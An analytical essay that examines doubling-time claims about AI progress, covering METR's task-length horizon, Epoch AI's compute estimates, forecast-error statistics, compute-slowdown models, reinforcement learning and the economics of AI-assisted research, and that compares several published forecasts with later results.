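These points justify a claim about task length, but not one about capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's seven-month doubling time to calculate that within six years AI will be "over 1000 times as capable" as today. Six years is 10.3 doublings, which gives a factor of about 1,250, but that factor applies to the length of the tasks AI can complete. A model that can complete a 1,000-hour project instead of a one-hour task may be enormously more useful, or it may still fail at everything METR's tasks leave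 out. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world work, but even if it applied perfectly, it would still be a trend in task length.

### Two doubling times from one set of chip sales

Epoch AI has published two doubling times for the world's AI computing capacity. *AI chip production*, with estimates from January 2026, gives seven months (90 percent interval of 6 to 8 months), or growth of 3.3x a year since 2022. An analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You from October 2026 gives nine months, or 2.5x a year since 2024.

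Both figures are growth rates of a flow. The newer analysis covers the capacity added each quarter, and the older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. The older page refers to "total available computing capacity", which is a stock, but its method does not measure the growth of that total.

Most of the gap comes from the periods the data cover. The older page's table shows total sales of 0.92 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. Sales grew 4.2-fold in a year and a half, or 2.6x a year, which is a doubling time of 8.7 months. When measured from 2024, the older data give almost the same result as the newer data.

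The later start leaves out the sixfold growth of 2023, which Epoch AI links to the rush for Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia is the only company the older table covers from the beginning, so its sales can be used to isolate the effect of the start date. They grew 3.7x a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but 2.6x a year when measured from the first quarter of 2024.

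The set of companies counted also changed. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter Epoch's data only in 2024, and their addition looks like growth, so the seven-month figure is probably somewhat too short. Epoch expects the effect to be small because these companies accounted for less than 10 percent of production. Its own table shows that this is true of all the computing power sold up to then. But Epoch fits its line to quarterly sales, and the companies supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in their first three months in the data.

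Total capacity sold did grow faster than quarterly sales in this period, doubling every 6.7 months rather than every 8.7. Cumulative sales in the table were about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total at about 16 million by the end of September 2025. After a surge, each new quarter's sales are large compared with everything sold before, so the total keeps growing quickly even when sales growth has slowed. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, growth in the total would gradually fall to the same rate.

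The number of chips sold is also higher than the number in use. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one or two quarters to install, only 12 to 16 million of those were running.

Growth clearly slowed at the end of 2023, though the two headlines alone might suggest that it slowed during 2026. Epoch sees some signs of further slowing since 2023, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, show up in its accounts.

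### How quickly forecasts go wrong

The uncertainty interval around a doubling time describes how precisely past data determine the trend. Forecasts have larger errors, and data on other technologies provide some evidence of how large those errors are.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data on 62 technologies. They fitted several simple formulas to the early years of each series and compared the predictions for later years with the actual costs. Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, predicted best. Moore's law, which they defined as an exponential fall in cost over time, was a close second. The results were similar because production tended to grow exponentially, in which case both formulas predict nearly the same costs.

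In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) worked out how the error of such a forecast should grow. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. A forecaster doesn't know the constant and has to estimate it from m past yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is then

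σ² × (τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ comes from future shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which pushes the forecast further off in the same direction every year. The two parts are equal when τ equals m. If a forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back, most of the expected error comes from the trend itself.

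Farmer and Lafond checked the simple formula for forecast error against the history of 53 technologies. The actual errors grew about as expected once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next. That carryover makes forecasts less accurate than the simple formula implies.

Suppose a quantity has grown 5x a year for six years, as training compute has, and that its yearly growth typically varies by half a doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration. Measured in doublings, σ is 0.5. Four years ahead, the variance is

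0.25 × (4 + 16/6) ≈ 1.67,

and the standard deviation is 1.29 doublings. A 95 percent range extends about 2.5 doublings either way, which is a factor of 5.8. The central forecast is 625-fold growth, and the range runs from about 110-fold to 3,600-fold. With only two years of past data, the range would extend by a factor of more than 10 in each direction.

This formula still assumes a constant underlying growth rate, so an interval calculated from past variation does not account for a change in that rate. Extending OpenAI's 3.4-month trend to July 2025 missed by about ten doublings, even from the more favorable starting point. With five years of data, a forecast nearly eight years ahead and the same σ of 0.5, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 doublings. The miss was more than four times that size because the growth rate had changed, and ordinary yearly variation does not explain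 it.

### Rivals, inputs and end dates

Naming a rival curve helps only if its predictions differ soon enough for people to check them. Two exponentials with doubling times of seven and nine months take 31.5 months to differ by a factor of two, so someone who can measure the quantity only to within a factor of two would need at least that long to tell them apart. A rival with a different shape can be ruled out much sooner. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data had a ceiling so close to the latest results that new models passed it within months.

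A doubling-time claim should also state its inputs, because the trend may change if they stop growing. Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well, and they can't be told apart while production grows exponentially. If production stops growing, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts that the fall will slow. Data from years of growth alone can't show which will happen. Training compute has grown mainly because budgets have, so past data also can't show how it would change if budgets stopped growing.

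A claim that a trend will continue "if investment continues" must put a number on that investment, because otherwise any miss could be blamed on investment. Suppose a forecaster predicts that training compute will grow 5x a year as long as spending on the largest runs grows at least 3x. The forecast fails if spending grows that much but compute doesn't grow 5x, and it remains untested if spending grows more slowly.

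The need for an end date is obvious when doubling times are very short. Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Readers can accept the measurement without expecting that much growth, but a forecast based on it must state how many months the doubling will last.

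### Five claims against the list

In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that a new version of Moore's law "could start soon", in which "the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every 18 months". This claim can be compared with four that rest on data.

| | Moore, 1975 | OpenAI, 2018 | Altman, 2023 | METR, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2 years | 3.4 months | 18 months | 7 months | 9 months |
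| Quantity and unit | Components per chip | Petaflop/s-days per training run | "Intelligence", no unit | Human time for tasks done half the time | H100-equivalents |
| Ratio scale | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for task length | Yes |
| Items counted | Most complex chips | 15 selected systems | The universe | Record-setting models | AI chips sold worldwide |
| Stock or flow | Not needed | Not needed | Stock | Not needed | Flow |
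| Data window | 1959–1975 | 2012–2017 | None | 2019–2025 | Since 2024 |
| Fit and interval | Line, no interval | Line, no interval | None | Line, 166 to 240 days | Fitted trend |
| Rival curve | The old yearly doubling | None | None | Tested later by others | Further slowdown |
| Inputs | Chip area, line width, cleverness | More chips and money, no amounts | None | No amounts | None |
| End date | None | "Several more years" | None | About five years | None; describes the past |
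| Result that counts as failure | None | None | None | None | None |

Moore gave no interval, but he is the only one of the five who broke the growth into its sources and estimated how much each had left. This helped him more than an interval would have, because the growth rate was about to change and make the old trend wrong. METR has the most complete statistics. Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend about five years, to software tasks that take people a month, so a skeptic can work out what result would contradict the forecast, even though the paper does not name one.

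Epoch's nine-month doubling time isn't a forecast, so the empty cells at the bottom of its column are a flaw only when someone else quotes the figure as a prediction.

Altman's remark can't be tested as it stands. It even leaves open whether the new law has started. To turn it into a forecast, one has to replace "intelligence" with something countable, and the computing power of AI chips is the obvious candidate:

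*From the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, the total computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide, in H100-equivalents as Epoch AI counts them, will double every 18 months and so grow fourfold. This assumes that yearly spending on AI chips does not fall below its 2026 level. The rival forecast is Epoch's nine-month doubling, which gives 16-fold growth. The claim fails if the total grows less than 2.8-fold or more than 8-fold, which would mean a doubling time outside the range of 12 to 24 months.*

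In this form the claim is modest. If sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year through 2026, that year's sales will make up about 60 percent of the total. If spending then stays flat for three years while each dollar buys 49 percent more computing power every year, the total would still grow about fivefold. Altman's 18-month doubling requires only fourfold growth over the same period. If spending keeps rising as it has, the total will double in less than 18 months and the claim will be wrong.

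## Capability growth compared with compute growth

Knowing how fast the world's computing power will grow is not enough to predict what AI will be able to do with it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows 10x a year. This figure is the product of yearly growth of 1.5x in hardware, 2.5x in investment and 3x in algorithms, rounded down. The report does not settle whether capabilities also grow exponentially or only by a steady amount each year.

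### Diminishing returns to compute

Language models learn by predicting text, and researchers call their prediction error the loss. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the loss falls as a power of compute:

L = L₀ + K × C^(−κ).

C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and K and κ are constants that researchers fit to data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses 0.063 for κ. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.063), which is 0.865, so it gets rid of 13.5 percent. To halve the removable error, a developer needs

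2^(1/0.063) ≈ 60,000

times as much compute, or almost 16 doublings. At 5x a year that takes just under seven years, and at Moore's two-year pace it takes 32. The next halving requires another 60,000-fold increase.

Lu argues that C in this formula is an abstract amount of work, and that the resources it requires depend on how efficiently hardware and software carry it out. Suppose a developer has the same supply of machines and power each year and adds each year's compute to a running total. Ten years of this removes 14 percent of the removable error if efficiency never improves, and 25 percent if efficiency doubles every two years. Lu concludes that AI needs repeated efficiency doublings to keep advancing, much as the chip industry did. So far developers have been able to spend more instead, and spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in the largest training runs, so the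 argument will matter more once budgets stop growing.

Prediction error is also only loosely related to usefulness. A model whose prediction error falls by a few percent may solve problems it always failed before, or it may hardly seem different.

### Chess, Go, weather and proteins

A more direct approach is to compare computing power with performance at a particular job. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) did this for several fields and found that steady improvement in each took exponential growth in computing power.

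| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo rating points | 31 | 88 percent |
| Go programs | 246 Elo rating points | 104 | 49 percent |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 22 | 94 percent |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87 percent |

A chess program needs much more computation for each extra move it looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means considering a million. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The US weather agency's average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew 48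 percent a year. At a rate of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, that growth accounts for about 2.6 degrees of the 2.8-degree improvement.

The percentages in the last column probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Programs and computers improved over the same years, so comparing performance with computing power alone counts some of the gains from better programs as gains from computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. They defend their causal interpretation with engineers' own experiments, and in chess their figures agree fairly well with the expectations of Deep Blue's designers, who predicted a gain of about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed. The evidence for the protein result is weaker, because only five entries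 in the folding contests, out of about 200 papers, came with enough information to estimate their computing power.

How poor these returns are depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess programs gained a constant 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so each 242-point gain multiplied a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Temperature error has no comparable alternative scale, which makes weather the clearest case of diminishing returns in the table.

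### Why task length might follow compute

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially along with compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what this implies if compute growth slows.

Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute and A the algorithmic efficiency, so that A × C is effective compute. If the horizon is a power of effective compute,

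Y = k × (A × C)^γ,

then its growth rate is

g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C).

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a quantity with twice the growth rate has half the doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues derive the power law. They start from an unspecified smooth function and show that it must be a power function if the horizon and compute both grow at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025.

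Better algorithms have to come from somewhere, and in this model they come from experiments. If E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires

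g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

If efficiency grows faster than this for a while, A^β outgrows E^λ and slows it down again. At present growth rates, half of any such gap closes within months. Finally, if training and experiments both use compute that grows at the rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The growth rate of the horizon is a constant multiple of g, the growth rate of compute, so halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. Slower compute growth slows the horizon's growth both because training runs grow more slowly and because researchers find fewer ways to make them efficient.

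The model does not include researchers, human or artificial, as a limit on progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. In a rough calculation with OpenAI's numbers, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which fits the model's emphasis on experiments but does not show that adding researchers without more chips would fail to speed up progress.

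### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Within a family, A is constant, so a plot of the horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family.

The paper measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. One slope for all the groups explained most of the variation within them, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

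The lines flattened somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest had less data than its size called for. Replacing actual compute with the amount an ideally balanced training run would have needed for the same loss gave an R² of 0.949 and a slope, γ, of about 0.45. Ten times the training compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon through training compute alone takes 4.6 times as much.

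This supports the first half of the derivation but does not test the second, because comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show whether developing better algorithms depends on compute for experiments. The evidence also comes from two model families that do not use the long chains of reasoning responsible for much of the recent progress.

### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, reported by The Information, which imply that growth in compute will slow around 2028. If the old trend continued, a model would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but the slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80 percent reliability on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years.

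The effect is easy to reproduce from a more recent starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. The gap between them is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | Spring 2028 |
| 14 months | 53 months | Summer 2030 |

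The last row recalculates the second, assuming that compute growth halves immediately. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At seven months per doubling, the wait would be 35 months from the low end of that interval and 9 months from the high end.

A slowdown delays horizons at higher reliability for longer because more of their doublings happen after it begins. If the horizon doubles every seven months for 14 months and every 14 months after that, a 50 percent horizon that starts at 12 hours reaches 167 hours about 13 months later than it would have without the slowdown. An 80 percent horizon that starts at 2.4 hours, a fifth of that length, needs more than six doublings to reach 167 hours. All but two of them happen at the slower pace, so the delay is 29 months.

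A curve that allows for the apparent flattening in the Llama and Qwen data fits better, with an R² of 0.972. If the flattening is real, the projected delay before AI can complete week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

Starting from 12-hour tasks, even a seven-month doubling time puts month-long tasks in 2028, a year earlier than the trend on which Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast. A slowdown beginning in 2028 would then come too late to delay that milestone much.

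### Compute growth slowed while capabilities sped up

Since 2023, compute growth has slowed while capability growth has sped up, whereas the two rates should change together if they are proportional. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, which is half the earlier growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's doubling times also became shorter.

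Chip sales are a poor measure of the compute in the formula, though. They cover every company and include chips for serving customers, while training compute for frontier language models has kept growing about 5x a year. A fairer test uses one leading developer's research spending. OpenAI's spending on compute for training and experiments rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If each dollar also bought 49 percent more computing power, the compute grew about 2.7x, doubling about every eight months. From 2018 to 2025, it had doubled roughly every seven months. Horizons, meanwhile, were doubling every three to four months.

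Delays could explain part of this. Chips sold in the surge of 2023 took months to install, and researchers needed more time to train better models on them. But the effect of the surge should have faded by 2026, and the top ECI score still rose 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5.

GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the rule that better models need more training compute. Each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times as much as the one before, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's behavior and problem-solving, accounts for the difference. Most language models had used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more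 productive, so developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more training problems and more time, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023.

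The model does not refute Whitfill and colleagues, because they count compute for experiments as well as training, and OpenAI's total probably rose. But it violates their assumption that the two grow together, and relaxing that assumption makes the puzzle worse. If final training runs use a tenth of research compute and that amount stops growing, their equation predicts only a little over half as much growth in the horizon for the same growth in total research compute.

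The same problem appears over a longer period. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. The models with the most compute were often not the best ones. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose about 17-fold, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 94 minutes for o3. With a slope of 0.45, tripling compute would account for a factor of 1.6. For the rest, algorithmic efficiency would have had to improve about 180-fold in 25 months, or 12x a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an average of 3.5x from METR's data, with an interval from about 2x to 37x.

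So either algorithms improved several times as fast as usual, or something else lengthened the horizon. Both explanations are compatible with the long-run relationship, because the formula for algorithmic progress describes a steady state, and a breakthrough can raise efficiency well above it for a time. In forecasts two or three years ahead, such a breakthrough can matter more than compute growth.

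### Reinforcement learning

The new post-training techniques rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI found that the break in its capability trends coincided with the first reasoning models. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out intermediate steps, and companies let them use more compute for each answer. The timing alone is not enough to tell how much each change contributed to the break.

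Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because developers were doing so little of it. Tripling a stage that takes 1 percent of the budget raises the total cost by 2 percent. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would catch up with pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year and training compute to start rising again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. Outsiders have had trouble checking this forecast.

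Toby Ord argues, in a summary posted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or than giving models more compute per answer. Reinforcement learning could still have produced a large initial gain. But if he is right, developers have already made the gains that took little compute, and capability growth should slow unless they find another technique or return to larger training runs. ECI shows no sign of this slowdown up to September 2026.

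### More compute per answer

A model that works longer on each problem can do better without any change in its training. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to this. If Ord is right, the trend in METR's chart partly reflects a growing willingness to spend money on running models, and it could stop when running them for longer becomes too expensive.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord considers how much an AI agent costs to run on a task as well as how long the task takes a person. If a model with a one-hour horizon costs $5 to run on a one-hour task and its successor costs $40 on an eight-hour task, the cost per hour of human work is $5 for both. If the successor costs $160 instead, its hourly cost is $20, and if that trend continued, the agent would eventually cost more than the person. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier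 are rising exponentially.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a reply that reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the cost of AI with the cost of human labor on the same tasks, and finds that this ratio has not risen at the 50 percent horizon across successive leading models. Among the tasks models complete, longer ones are no more expensive relative to human labor than shorter ones. When the reply recalculates the trend with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubles about every three months. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, that cap is $30 for an eight-hour task.

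The spending limit is strong evidence against the idea that horizons grow only because AI is becoming less affordable. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they grow because models use more compute. Better chips and more efficient software let $30 buy more computation each year, so a model can use more compute per task and stay under the limit. With a constant cost ratio, the cost of a task at the horizon also doubles whenever the horizon does. More compute per task may therefore have contributed substantially to the trend, but at prices that customers have little reason to refuse.

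### AI-assisted research

AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, so progress could be speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. (Parker Whitfill is also one of the authors of this paper, which drops the assumption that only compute limits research.)

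They ask when the loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in chips or staff. The condition is

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

The first term is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. The last is set to 6.5, based on the relationship between ECI and the logarithm of training compute, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per ECI point.

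The best available estimate of the actual figure is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in early 2026, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. ECI rose 16 points over roughly that period, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent a point. Progress on engineering tasks also overstates progress in research as a whole, since researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

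The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate. The paper's survey of the evidence includes a figure of 10x a year for algorithmic progress. Using that figure instead of 3x doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate but still above the range from METR's survey. The response also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

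A loop below the threshold can still amplify an improvement. At 9 percent a point, its strength is about 0.56. If additional researchers improve algorithms by 10 percent, the better AI eventually adds another 5.6 percent, then 3.2 percent, and so on, for a total of about 23 percent.

AI-assisted research cannot have started the acceleration, which began in 2024, before anyone had shown that AI made engineers faster. It also isn't needed to explain the pace since then. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 10x a year. At 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, that growth would raise ECI by 15 points a year, close to the observed 14. The match is rough because models with more compute also tend to be newer, so the 6.5 points already include some algorithmic progress.

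Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a loop might speed up some kinds of progress and then stall. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. AI may likewise get much better at tasks that software can check, such as optimizing code, without improving as much at the rest. That would fit Epoch AI's benchmark findings, which showed the acceleration in measures dominated by programming and mathematics.

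Compute may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Other work by Gundlach and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5x a year for frontier models but only 1.5x a year for small ones, because some new methods help only at large scale. If that is generally true, a company that stopped enlarging its training runs would gain less and less from better algorithms, however many AI researchers it had. This is the strongest reason to expect a long slowdown in compute growth to eventually slow capability growth, even though the link has been hard to see since 2024.

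### How forecasts of the time horizon have fared

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological-anchors report had underestimated algorithmic progress, published a forecast for METR's time-horizon measure on January 14, 2026. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

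Within weeks, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, by then working at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave more weight to the individual results than to the 12-hour estimate, which she did not take literally. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Agents had also built an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

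The two forecasts imply very different growth rates. Growth from five hours to 24 in 13 months is a doubling every 5.7 months, while growth from 12 hours to 100 between February and December is a doubling about every three and a half months. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, above Cotra's original 20th percentile with more than seven months left in the forecast period. The tasks used for that estimate cannot measure whether the horizon has passed 40 hours, or 100.

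Whitfill and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was also too low. They projected that compute would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028, so their forecast was nearly the same as METR's seven-month trend, which Mythos had already exceeded by May. Both forecasts started from the long-run average, although the recent rate was faster. Cotra had noticed the faster rate and adjusted for it, but not by enough.

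Forecasters have also given probabilities for a broader acceleration. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert estimate was 20 percent and the median superforecaster estimate was 8 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Cotra's January forecast included a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after the Opus 4.6 result she thought it was about right again.

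Cotra's forecast of 100 hours may be hard to judge even with longer tasks. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person months can usually be split among a team working in parallel. Planned Obsolescence suggests that agents able to complete 80-hour tasks reliably might manage much larger projects by dividing them up, though probably not all of them, because someone has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it. If that works, the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching improvement in the underlying model. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead, which would make the same progress look slower.
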